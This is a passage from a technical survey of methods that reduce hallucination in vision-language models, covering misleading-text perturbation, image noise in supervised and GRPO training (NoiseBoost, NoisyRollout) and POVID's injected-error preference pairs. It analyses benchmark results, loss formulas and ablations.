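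Caption length alone could account for the difference between these versions. Suppose that every mention has the same independent chance of being wrong, and that the number of mentions is proportional to the length. If the length changes from $L$ to $L'$, a CHAIR-s of $C$, written as a fraction, becomes

$$C' = 1 - (1-C)^{L'/L}$$

From the full-warning version's 36.1 per cent at length 89, the formula predicts 33.8 per cent at length 82 and 32.5 per cent at length 78. The reported values are 33.6 and 32.3 per cent.

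The same calculation leaves most of the first drop unexplained. Shortening the baseline's captions from 100 to 89 would lower CHAIR-s only from 54.2 to 50.1, whereas it fell to 36.1. Errors tend to come late in captions, so losing the end removes more than a proportional share of them. But this would explain the fall in CHAIR-i from 15.0 to 10.4 only if more than half of the objects mentioned in the missing part were absent from the image. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for longer captions, and by the same arithmetic their results imply an error rate of about 39 per cent in the added part. The comparison is rough because those captions came from an older model and a different request.

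Recall is the best evidence that shorter captions don't fully explain the first drop. It rose slightly, from 45.8 to 46.5, so the captions seem to have become shorter without losing correct content. However, Chen and colleagues measured recall and CHAIR on different images, and they don't give a unit for length. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports all three measures together for a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. CHAIR-s fell from 48.8 to 31.0, while recall went from 77.7 to 75.8 and average length from 98.7 to 93.5. Reporting PerturboLLaVA's results in the same way would largely settle how much of the first drop comes from shorter captions.

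Removing the warnings may still have had its own effect. Scores on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images and language-driven errors, rose from 47.5 to 49.6, and caption length can't directly explain that. But random text raised the score to 49.0, so the gain doesn't depend on text that contradicts the picture.

Relevance matters a great deal for CHAIR. Random text left CHAIR-i at 15.0 and lowered CHAIR-s by less than two points, so extra text alone cannot explain PerturboLLaVA's improvement on this metric. Relevance matters less for HalFscore, where random text raised precision by 3.8 points, more than half of the 6.2-point gain from relevant text.

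The MMBench score is highest with the full warning and falls below the baseline without one. A plausible reason is that the warning shows the model when to discount text. Without it, the model may learn to distrust text in general, including context that it needs. Even with a warning, misleading text can still produce errors for the training to correct, because models follow such instructions poorly. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its preference for the text only from 16.8 to 14.2 per cent.

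### Tests with misleading text in the input

None of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used puts misleading text before the question, so their results show that the training helps with ordinary captions, but not whether the model has learned to resist the kind of text it was trained on. Deng and colleagues gave ten models a description that supported a wrong answer, along with a warning that the text might contain errors. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on a set of everyday visual questions fell from 79 to 29 per cent and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 86 to 51, while GPT-4o's fell only from 78 to 71. They also tested accurate descriptions, since a model could otherwise do well by rejecting all text. They report that fine-tuning on varied text reduced the models' bias towards the text.

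In *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning*, Park, Qian and colleagues (2024) had already trained a model in much the same way as PerturboLLaVA and tested it with the misleading text present. They inserted extra questions and answers into LLaVA's training conversations, some of them optimized to cause later errors. With an adversarial exchange before the test question, LLaVA-1.5's scores fell by an average of 13.1 per cent on question answering and 21.0 per cent on captioning. After this training, the drops were 5.4 and 1.4 per cent.

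Park and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving the injected text out of the loss. The inserted exchanges contain answers, which LLaVA's usual training would teach the model to imitate. When the loss included those answers, accuracy on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams, was 32.8 per cent even with no misleading exchange in the test, compared with 47.2 per cent when the loss skipped them.

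Unlike Chen and colleagues, Park and colleagues varied the amount of injected text. They concluded that more of it makes the model more robust, but on IconQA it made the model better at the task without making it more resistant to misleading text. Accuracy under attack rose from 40.4 per cent with one injected exchange per conversation to 50.0 with one in every round. Accuracy without an attack rose more, from 55.0 to 68.6, so the drop caused by an attack grew from 14.6 to 18.6 points.

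Later studies address the same problem with different methods, so they don't replicate PerturboLLaVA. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B against hallucinations caused by the prompt, but chose its training settings by their gains on hallucination benchmarks, which can inflate its results. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) selects training data by how much information the image adds. It also tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5 with conflicting captions in the input and found only a marginal improvement, which supports Chen and colleagues' view that over-reliance on text needs a remedy in training. *Decoding by Perturbation* (2026) instead changes words in the prompt while the model is answering, and uses an object detector to make sure the replacements aren't in the image.

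*When Helpful Text Hurts* (2026) found that contradictory text still lowers the accuracy of the models it tested. It excluded fine-tuned models because fine-tuning can improve scores through general gains in ability or learned rules of thumb, without making a model rely less on unreliable text. The same doubt applies to PerturboLLaVA. Testing it with accurate, misleading and irrelevant text before the question would show whether it weighs text against the image or has learned to ignore whatever text comes first.

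## Noise added to the image: NoiseBoost and NoisyRollout

PerturboLLaVA needs another model to write misleading text for each question. Adding noise to the image is much simpler, because the same noise works for any question, but it can hide what the correct answer mentions. *NoiseBoost* (2024) added noise in supervised and preference training without changing the reference answers. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyRollout*, added noise in reinforcement learning, where a checker rewards any correct answer. The NoiseBoost experiments measured both hallucination and general ability, while the NoisyRollout experiments mostly measured accuracy in visual mathematics.

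### NoiseBoost: noise on the visual tokens

NoiseBoost leaves the pixels intact and adds noise after the connector, so the language model receives

$$z = \big[\,z_q,\ \phi\big(W_p\, g(X_v)\big)\big]$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the vision encoder, $W_p$ the connector, $z_q$ the embedded question and $\phi$ a function that adds Gaussian noise. The default setting adds noise half of the time, at a scale of 0.5. *NoiseBoost* doesn't relate this scale to the size of the visual tokens themselves, so it is hard to say how much information the noise destroys.

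The method is based on the argument that, as an answer gets longer, the language model uses certain words as anchors that summarise the text so far. Later words then attend to these anchors more than to the image. Noise makes the visual tokens harder to read, which should force the model to spread its attention more evenly between image and text.

It isn't obvious that adding noise to the image would make a model rely on it more. Suppose a model predicts a quantity from one visual feature with a variance of 1, and training adds independent noise with a variance of $\tau^2$. The weight that minimizes the squared error falls from 1 to $1/(1+\tau^2)$, or 0.8 when $\tau$ is 0.5. This suggests that a less reliable image would make the model rely more on the text. Noise could still affect how the model uses the image. If $k$ visual tokens carry the same information, averaging them cuts the noise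 variance to $\tau^2/k$, so training favors using many patches over relying on one. That would spread attention within the image without moving any from the text to the image. The direct evidence consists of attention maps for a street photograph in which the original model invented extra people, which is too little to settle the question.

For the main experiments, *NoiseBoost* retrained LLaVA-1.5 on the same 800,000 examples with and without noise. VizWiz, in the table below, is a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

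| Training | POPE | VizWiz | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 7B | 87.2 → 88.4 | 54.6 → 57.1 | 1501 → 1531 |
| Supervised, 13B | 88.3 → 88.4 | 59.8 → 61.5 | 1540 → 1580 |
| DPO | 86.3 → 87.2 | 53.9 → 54.7 | 1516 → 1528 |
| 30% of the labels | 86.0 → 87.4 | 44.1 → 54.9 | 1426 → 1509 |
| 50% of the labels | 86.9 → 88.0 | 54.3 → 55.2 | 1490 → 1553 |

The supervised gain on POPE is 1.2 points for the smaller model and almost nothing for the larger one. POPE also consists of yes-or-no questions, whereas the attention argument is about long answers, so a human evaluation of detailed captions is a better test of it. Annotators checked Qwen-VL's captions of 1,000 images and found 540 entirely correct after training with noise. *NoiseBoost* reports this as 8.1 per cent higher than the baseline, which would be about 500 if the increase is relative or 459 if it is in percentage points. Most of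 the improvement came from fewer misidentified and invented objects. This is the best evidence that NoiseBoost reduces hallucination in captions, although without caption lengths or a measure of coverage it is hard to rule out that the captions contained less detail.

In preference training, NoiseBoost adds noise to the visual tokens of the model being trained but not to those of the reference model. It worked best with more noise for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Suppose the noise lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by $\delta$ and leaves the rejected answer's unchanged. The bracket in the DPO loss then starts at $-\beta\delta$ instead of zero, so the pair's loss starts above $\log 2$ and the pair gets more weight in the gradient. The model can reduce that loss by learning to give the preferred answer from noisy visual tokens. POVID instead uses noisy images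 to produce rejected answers.

The last two rows of the table come from semi-supervised training, in which only some of the examples have reference answers. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, answers the remaining questions from clean images, and the model in training learns to give the same answers from noisy visual tokens. A confidence threshold filters the teacher's answers, but hallucinations the teacher is confident about can still become training targets. With half of the labels, the POPE score reached 88.0, compared with 87.2 for ordinary training on all the labels. But *NoiseBoost* gives no result for training on the teacher's answers without noise, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than the noise.

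Varying the amount of noise made little difference. When noise was added half of the time, the POPE score was 88.2 at scales of 0.1 and 0.3, 88.4 at 0.5, 88.1 at 0.7 and 87.9 at 0.9. Adding noise at a scale of 0.1 a tenth of the time gave 88.1, against 87.2 without noise. *NoiseBoost* presents this as robustness to the settings, but the amount of noise should matter more if the method worked by making the image harder to read. Some of the one-point gap may come from an unlucky baseline run, and there are no repeated runs to check this.

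Adding noise to the pixels lowered POPE to 86.0, and random cropping lowered it to 86.4, both below the baseline. *NoiseBoost* attributes this to distortions that change or remove an object while the reference answer still mentions it. Changing the image's colors, which leaves the objects recognizable, raised POPE to 88.6, slightly above NoiseBoost's score, but lowered MME to 1485.

### NoisyRollout: clean and noisy answers in one group

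NoisyRollout does add noise to the pixels, but it gives the model no fixed answer to imitate. Each training step on an image $I$ and a question $q$ goes as follows.

1. Make a distorted copy of the image, $\tilde I = T_{\alpha_t}(I)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the strength of the noise at step $t$.
2. Sample $n_1$ answers from the clean image and $n_2$ from the distorted one. The 7-billion-parameter model uses six of each.
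3. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Pool all the answers in one GRPO group and compute their advantages $\hat A_i$ as usual.
4. Update the weights as though every answer had come from the clean image.

The last step is the unusual one. The objective is

$$\frac{1}{n_1+n_2}\sum_{i}\min\!\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid I,q)}$$

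where $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled it and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the update. Both probabilities in $\rho_i$ are conditional on the clean image, even for answers that the model gave to the noisy one. The objective has no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, worked out what pooling does to the advantages when the group is half clean and half noisy. For a clean answer with reward $r_i$,

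$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r_{\text{clean}}}{s}+\frac{\bar r_{\text{clean}}-\bar r_{\text{noisy}}}{2s}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{clean}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{noisy}}$ are the average rewards of the two halves and $s$ is the standard deviation of the whole group. Noisy answers get the same second term with a minus sign. Suppose that four of the six clean answers are right but only one of the six noisy ones. Then $s$ is 0.49 and the second term is 0.51, so training favors the clean answers as a set. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.18 and each wrong one −0.85.

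A wrong answer to a noisy image is often the model's guess when it lacks visual detail. The update makes that guess less likely when the image is clear. If all six answers to the clean image are right, ordinary GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, but wrong answers to the noisy image in the same group create them. Liu and colleagues describe these differences as an implicit contrastive signal that refines perception. The signal is indirect because the reward still covers only the final answer and its format.

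Updating on the clean image creates a mismatch, because the noisy answers were sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid\tilde I,q)$. The usual correction for sampling from a different distribution would put that probability in the denominator of $\rho_i$, but NoisyRollout doesn't do this. At the start of an update, $\rho_i$ is therefore 1 even for an answer that the model would almost never give to the clean image, and stronger noise produces more such answers.

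Liu and colleagues also tried updating the model on the image each answer came from. This removed the mismatch but gave no meaningful improvement over plain GRPO. In another variant, they subtracted a fixed penalty, for example 0.1, from the reward of every answer generated from a noisy image. Training quickly diverged because the model learned to tell these answers from the clean-image ones instead of improving its visual perception.

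### The noise and its schedule

*NoisyRollout* specifies the noise only as Gaussian, with a strength measured in "noise steps". A later method with similar noise, *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), writes out a formula of its own:

$$I_{\text{noise}}=\sqrt{1-b}\;I+\sqrt{b}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\mathbf I)$$

Here $b$ runs from 0, the original image, to 1, pure noise. Both methods reduce the noise during training, which is called annealing. NoisyRollout's schedule is

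$$\alpha_t=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(t-\gamma)/t_{\max}}}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the initial strength, $t_{\max}$ the total number of training steps, $\gamma$ the midpoint of the decline and $\lambda$ its steepness.

For the 7-billion-parameter model on the smaller training set, $\alpha_0$ is 500, $t_{\max}$ is 60, $\gamma$ is 40 and $\lambda$ is 30. With these values, the noise drops abruptly around step 40. It is still 497 at step 30 and 462 at step 35, then falls to 250 at step 40, 38 at step 45 and 3 at step 50. During the last ten steps, the "noisy" images are practically clean, and the method reduces to plain GRPO.

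Without annealing, the noise stayed constant and training broke down at around step 45. Accuracy on problems like those in training ended at 43.9 per cent, against 54.9 with annealing. On other benchmarks the difference was smaller, 58.0 against 59.2. Liu and colleagues also tried two other schedules, a power function and an exponential one, which scored about 1.5 points lower on average but still beat plain GRPO. As printed, the exponential formula lowers the noise by only 2 per cent over the whole run, leaving it nearly constant, so it probably contains a misprint.

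### Reasoning accuracy and hallucination

Liu and colleagues trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, keeping the vision encoder frozen. They used two training sets, 2,100 geometry problems from Geometry3K and 6,400 school mathematics problems from MMK12. Four of the five benchmarks outside the training data also test mathematics with figures. The fifth, HallusionBench, tests perception. These are the results for the smaller model trained on Geometry3K:

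| | MathVerse | MathVision | MathVista | WeMath | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 | 25.0 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 50.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 | 67.4 | 69.8 |
| NoisyRollout | 53.2 | 28.5 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 72.1 |

Both methods sampled 12 answers per question, so the comparison is fair on compute. The average gain over plain GRPO is 2.0 points here, 1.1 for the same model on MMK12, and 0.8 to 0.9 for the larger model. Liu and colleagues repeated the first comparison with four random seeds for the training data and found gains between 1.2 and 2.0 points, so the effect is small but fairly reliable. Making plain GRPO's answers more varied by raising the sampling temperature increased the average over six benchmarks by at most half a point, while adding noise to the images raised it by 2.3.

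On HallusionBench, the untrained model scored 64.6 when prompted to reason before answering and 71.2 when it answered directly. NoisyRollout scored 72.1 with reasoning, only 0.9 points above the untrained model's direct answers. Most of the apparent gain in perception therefore comes from recovering the points the untrained model lost when it reasoned first.

Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the visual details (lengths, angles and labels in mathematical figures) in 300 of the two trained models' solutions, and NoisyRollout won more often. Neither test shows whether a model invents fewer objects when it describes a photograph.

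### How much noise, and of what kind

Liu and colleagues varied the initial strength of the noise on Geometry3K:

| Initial noise steps | 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 550 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K test | 51.4 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 39.6 | diverged |
| Average of the five other benchmarks | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 57.7 | diverged |

Accuracy rises steadily up to 500 and then collapses. At 550, the score on Geometry3K falls back to the untrained model's 39.4, and at 600 training fails. Liu and colleagues explain that almost none of the answers to such distorted images are right. These answers make up half of each group and have little in common with the model's answers to clear images. The best setting is close to the point of collapse and depends on the data. On a sample of MMK12, it was 450.

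Accuracy is less sensitive to the share of noisy answers. Averaged over Geometry3K and the five other benchmarks, it was 56.3 with no noisy answers, 57.4 when a quarter of the group was noisy, 58.5 at half, 57.9 at three quarters, and 57.8 when all were noisy.

Cropping and rotating the image instead of adding noise made training diverge, and so did choosing one of the three distortions at random. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of critical information. But Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Matters* that the same kinds of distortion were much less harmful under GRPO. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with three objectives and measured its average accuracy on the four mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 49.6.

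| Distortion during training | Supervised | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.3 |
| Very strong Gaussian noise | 49.6 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| Heavy blur | 47.4 | 40.4 | 52.3 |
| Cropping half the image | 50.1 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Small rotation | 50.5 | 50.6 | 53.3 |

The outcome probably differed in part because Li and colleagues used the same distorted image to sample the answers and to update the model, which avoided NoisyRollout's mismatch. Their rotations were also small, about 15 degrees in either direction.

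The results differ more across this table's columns than across its rows. Supervised training and DPO push the model towards a fixed answer even when blur has made the figure unreadable, so the model learns to state things it can't see. Under GRPO, an unreadable figure usually leads only to wrong answers, so all the advantages are zero and the example contributes nothing to training. Lucky guesses still earn a reward, and Hallucination-as-Cue tests how much this can affect training by replacing images altogether. Li and colleagues recommend gentler distortions: placing an unrelated picture beside the image, blending in a faint second picture, and small rotations. Choosing among these three at random raised the averages to 51.3, 52.5 and 54.4. *Vision Matters* measured only mathematics, so its results don't show whether any of these distortions changes hallucination.

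### Later tests on hallucination benchmarks

Jerge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with NoisyRollout again and added POPE to the tests. The average over the five original benchmarks rose from 52.0 with plain GRPO to 56.2, but most of the gain came from WeMath, which rose by 15.2 points. The other four rose by an average of 1.4. HallusionBench rose by 0.5, less than in any of the four runs Liu and colleagues reported. Accuracy on POPE fell from 86.8 to 86.5.

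Jerge and colleagues conclude that image noise does worse on hallucination. However, their significance test compares it with their own method, which adds noise to the model's last hidden state just before the first word of the answer and scored 87.0 on POPE. Image noise scored only 0.3 points below plain GRPO in a single run, which looks like no effect. The improvement in mathematics seems real but uneven, with no sign that it carries over to questions about whether an object is present.

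*ViRA* (2026) describes ConsistRoll, which pairs answers to an image with answers to a perturbed copy of it. If both answers in a pair are right, each gets a bonus of 0.5 on top of its ordinary reward of 1. This favors solutions that stay correct when the image is perturbed, whereas NoisyRollout gives every right answer the same reward.

In *NoisyGRPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2025) achieved the clearest reduction in hallucination. They trained on 13,000 general questions about images, most of them open-ended. The model generates each of the four answers in a group from a copy of the image with its own random noise level, anywhere from none to nearly pure noise, and the update again uses the clean image. The advantage combines the reward with the noise level, on the assumption that answers to cleaner images are more trustworthy. With the published settings, the noise level accounts for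 about three quarters of the combined score when two of the four answers are right and everything else is equal.

On AMBER's free descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned at least one absent object in 28.9 per cent of its answers after plain GRPO and 23.9 per cent after NoisyGRPO. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 4.9 to 4.2 per cent. Coverage also fell, from 64.3 to 63.2 per cent, but this drop is too small to explain much of the improvement. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with an absent object barely changed, from 44.6 to 44.3 per cent, even though its average on MMStar, a test of general ability, rose by 3.7 points.

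Qiu and colleagues also tested the noise without the adjusted advantage, and it did worse than plain GRPO on MMStar. This seems to contradict *NoisyRollout*, but Qiu and colleagues had no clean half in each group, did not anneal the noise, and used some images that were almost entirely noise. Liu and colleagues had found that training fails when the noise is too strong or lasts too long.

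## Hallucinations written into correct answers: POVID

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, which uses two kinds of wrong answers as the rejected answers in DPO, so that the model learns to avoid them. GPT-4V creates the first kind by writing errors into correct answers. The second kind comes from the model itself when noise is added to the image. NoiseBoost and NoisyRollout also add noise to the image, but they still train the model towards correct answers.

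Other preference datasets of the time were often built by ranking model answers. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V graded answers from 12 models. Zhou and colleagues object that both answers in a ranked pair may be wrong, which leaves the model with no correct description to connect to the image. POVID needs no ranking because GPT-4V adds errors to a copy of an existing reference answer. Many later methods get their errors from the model being trained instead.

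### Errors written by GPT-4V

Zhou and colleagues drew 17,000 examples at random from LLaVA's instruction data, including captions, simple questions and reasoning tasks. They used the original answers as the preferred ones. For each example, they gave GPT-4V the image, the question and the original answer, and it wrote a version with the same main meaning but false details. For captions, they suggested adding objects that often appear in such scenes but not in this one, or giving wrong numbers, relations or attributes. For reasoning tasks, GPT-4V put the error in the reasoning and changed the conclusion only if the error required it.

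One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. In the original answer, one man stands, the other rows, and the one in a headscarf watches the television. GPT-4V's version adds fishing poles, changes the standing man to sitting, and has both men watching the television. The sentence about other boats in the background stays the same.

The original answers contain hallucinations too, as Yu and colleagues found when they checked LLaVA's data. This should matter less in DPO than in supervised training, because a false sentence that appears in both answers largely cancels out of the loss.

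### Errors triggered by noise

GPT-4V's errors are fixed before training starts, whereas the model's own errors change as it learns. The second half of POVID therefore generates rejected answers during training, from a noisy copy $v^n$ of the image $v$. The copy mixes the image with Gaussian noise by the same kind of formula as in *Thinking with Deltas*, and more noise steps make it noisier. At each position $i$, the model picks its most probable token given the noisy image, the question $x$ and the *correct* preceding tokens:

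$$y^n_{l,i}=\arg\max_{t}\;\pi_\theta(t\mid v^n,x,y_{w,<i})$$

Since every prediction starts from the correct text, one error can't cause another. The rejected answer stays close to the preferred one and should differ mainly where the model needs the image.

Predicting each token separately can also produce nonsense. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, found that it sometimes corrupts only part of a phrase. "A fire hydrant" could become "a traffic hydrant", because the model predicts the word after "traffic" as if it still followed "fire". The model would rarely write such a phrase by itself, so training against it helps little.

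The amount of noise also matters. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an unfinished sentence about a picture that contains a knife and a plate. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate" as the second object. With more noise, the most probable word is "pixel", because the model has started to describe the noise. Training the model to reject answers about pixels doesn't discourage it from inventing forks. Zhou and colleagues used 500 noise steps, but they don't report how other settings affect benchmark scores. Amirloo and colleagues found it difficult to choose one noise level that suits every image.

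### The combined loss

The loss for one example has a preferred answer $y_w$, GPT-4V's altered answer $y_l^t$ and the noise-triggered answer $y_l^n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}}=-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\Delta(y_w\mid v)-\beta_1\,\Delta(y_l^t\mid v)-\beta_2\,\Delta(y_l^n\mid v^n)\big)$$

As in ordinary DPO, $\Delta$ is an answer's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, given the image after the bar. The first term lowers the loss when the preferred answer becomes more probable than under the reference model. The second lowers it when GPT-4V's version becomes less probable, and the third lowers it when the noise-triggered answer becomes less probable. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how much each kind of error counts, but the published training settings don't include their values.

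In the third term, both probabilities depend on the noisy image. Training therefore discourages the error when the image is noisy, which helps with clear images only if the effect generalizes to them. The noise-triggered answer consists mostly of correct words, and the third term can make these less probable too. In ordinary DPO, words shared by both answers cancel, but here they cancel only partly because the images differ.

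Amirloo and colleagues noticed that POVID's public code uses a different loss, the average of two ordinary DPO losses, one for each rejected answer. The difference matters once the model has learned to avoid one kind of error but not the other. Suppose GPT-4V's rejected answer has become so improbable that its term adds 3 to the bracket, while the other two terms are still zero. In the published formula, the factor that scales the whole gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the noise-triggered answer has little influence even though the model hasn't learned from it yet. In the averaged version, the loss for the noise-triggered answer keeps its own factor of 0.5.

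Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in two stages. The first stage used ordinary DPO on only GPT-4V's errors for three passes through the data. The second added the noise-triggered errors for one more pass.

### Results and ablation

The table compares POVID with its two halves and with RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected the hallucinations in models' answers. All the trained versions use DPO on the same model. MMHal uses a GPT-4 model to score answers for hallucination and informativeness. The last three columns measure general ability.

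| | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | POPE | MMHal | MM-Vet | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 | 2.42 | 30.5 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4V's errors only | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.0 | 2.65 | 30.9 | 64.7 | 67.5 |
| Noise-triggered errors only | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.2 | 2.54 | 30.7 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| POVID (both) | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.9 | 2.69 | 31.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| RLHF-V data | 44.6 | 7.9 | 86.2 | 2.59 | 30.9 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

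Most of POVID's reduction in hallucination came from the errors GPT-4V wrote into correct answers. Training on these alone lowered CHAIR-s by 27.2 points, and adding noise-triggered errors lowered it by another 7.8. Zhou and colleagues write that image distortion improves all the benchmarks, but used alone it lowered the POPE score by 0.7 points.

A later comparison found a smaller drop in CHAIR-s than the original fall from 66.8 to 31.8. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports a CHAIR-s of 48.8 without POVID training and 35.2 with it. RLHF-V scored 29.7, which reverses the original ranking. POVID also lowered the perception score from 1,511 to 1,453 on MME, a benchmark missing from the original results tables. The size of POVID's effect, and its lead over RLHF-V's human corrections, therefore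 depend on how the captions are generated and scored.

### A test on a newer model

Neither paper gives caption lengths or coverage for POVID, so its lower CHAIR scores could partly reflect shorter captions. Amirloo and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on GPT-4V's errors alone and measured the object recall of its captions. They scored MMHal using GPT-4o with access to the image, because the original judge sometimes marked correct details as hallucinations.

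| | POPE | MMHal | Recall | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 86.4 | 2.75 | 68.1 | 43.9 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4V's errors, 17,000 pairs | 88.1 | 3.07 | 73.5 | 40.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4V's errors, 5,000 pairs | 88.2 | 2.93 | 71.8 | 43.4 | 81.9 |
| The same 5,000 with noise-triggered errors | 88.3 | 2.64 | 69.4 | 41.3 | 80.2 |

Recall rose as the hallucination scores improved, so the improvement didn't come just from leaving more out. Training on the full dataset lowered both measures of general ability, while training on 5,000 pairs gave much of the benefit with little loss of it.

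Adding noise-triggered errors made four of the five scores worse, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues had found on LLaVA-1.5. Amirloo and colleagues, who followed the public code, suspect the nonsensical answers caused this. They didn't test this separately, and the newer model may simply react differently to noise.

Their replacement, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), hides about 99 per cent of the visual tokens from the model. It keeps the opening of each sentence in the correct answer and lets the model finish the sentence, which avoids broken phrases. If the result means nearly the same as the original, the method tries again. On the same 5,000 images, BDHS achieved a recall of 75.6 and a LLaVA-Bench score of 86.3 without any help from GPT-4V. But its MMHal score was 2.71, slightly below the untrained model's. Generating the errors afresh during training raised that score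 to 2.99. BDHS is therefore a cheaper source of errors than GPT-4V, and the version that generates them during training does about as well on hallucination.

### Bootstrapped Preference Optimization

*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) also combined distorted images with written errors, but produced both using the model's own components. Noise was added to the encoded image features, and LLaVA-1.5 then wrote a complete answer, which avoids POVID's word-by-word corruption. In one example, "bear" became less probable as the noise increased, until words like "person" and "man" were more probable.

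For the written errors, Pi and colleagues used Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, instead of GPT-4V. They instructed Vicuna to alter the correct answers but keep them "common in reality", so its errors should be close to the language prior. Vicuna couldn't see the image and had to write as if it could, so some of its "errors" may be true by accident, such as an added object that the original caption left out.

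The dataset has about 168,000 examples, ten times as many as POVID's, and the loss is ordinary DPO. On Object HalBench, which measures hallucination in detailed descriptions, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 45.9 to 31.9 per cent, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 23.7 to 15.1 per cent. The model's MM-Vet score rose from 31.7 to 36.8. Supervised training on the preferred answers alone raised it only to 33.3, so most of the gain came from learning to rank preferred answers above rejected ones.

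Pi and colleagues also tested whether weakening the image was necessary. The model scored 32.4 on MM-Vet when its ordinary answers were used as the rejected ones, compared with 34.3 when its answers to weakened images were used. An ordinary answer may contain no error, and then the pair teaches the model to avoid a correct description. This comparison covers only general ability, and Pi and colleagues give no separate result for Vicuna's errors. Their experiments therefore don't show whether errors from the model's own language component work better than GPT-4V's.

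### Whether an outside model's errors are the right ones

A stronger model may write errors that the trained model would never make. DPO has no built-in way to focus on likely errors, because it measures changes in probability as ratios. Lowering one error's probability from 0.3 to 0.03 reduces the loss as much as lowering another's from 0.001 to 0.0001. The first change removes the error from 27 answers in 100, and the second from about one in 1,000.

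Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores answers, on POVID's pairs, using LLaVA-1.5 as the base. It picked the preferred answer in 99 per cent of new POVID pairs but only 24 per cent of RLHF-V pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent. In POVID the rejected answer is the edited text, while in RLHF-V the preferred answer is. They suggest that the reward model learned to prefer unedited text. DPO could learn the same shortcut from POVID's pairs, although the improved hallucination scores show that it learns more than that.

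POVID's noise-triggered errors are meant to meet the objection, since they come from the model itself and change as it trains. The follow-up, *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, goes further and argues that preference data from outside sources is less effective because a model can easily tell it apart. To test this, the researchers took 500 samples from LLaVA-1.5 and had GPT-4 turn the model's preferred answers into rejected ones. Judging by the probabilities the model assigned, GPT-4's versions were easier to distinguish from the preferred answers than the model's own rejected answers were. The paper calls this partial support. The test did not compare the results of training on the two kinds of answer.

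The method in that paper, CSR, has the model write several candidate answers and scores them mainly by how well they match the image according to CLIP. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the next training pair. After three rounds, CHAIR-s was 21.0, compared with 35.2 for POVID, while average caption length fell only from 89 to 83. But CSR also changes the preferred answers and repeats the training, so we can't attribute its lower CHAIR-s to the source of the errors alone.

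In POVID's own ablation, however, GPT-4V's errors reduced hallucination more than the trained model's own errors did. An injected error can be useful without coming from the trained model, but it must be plausible. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), in which the trained model writes the errors, found that inserting objects without regard to context produced absurdities such as a man "holding cars" and made the training pairs less effective.

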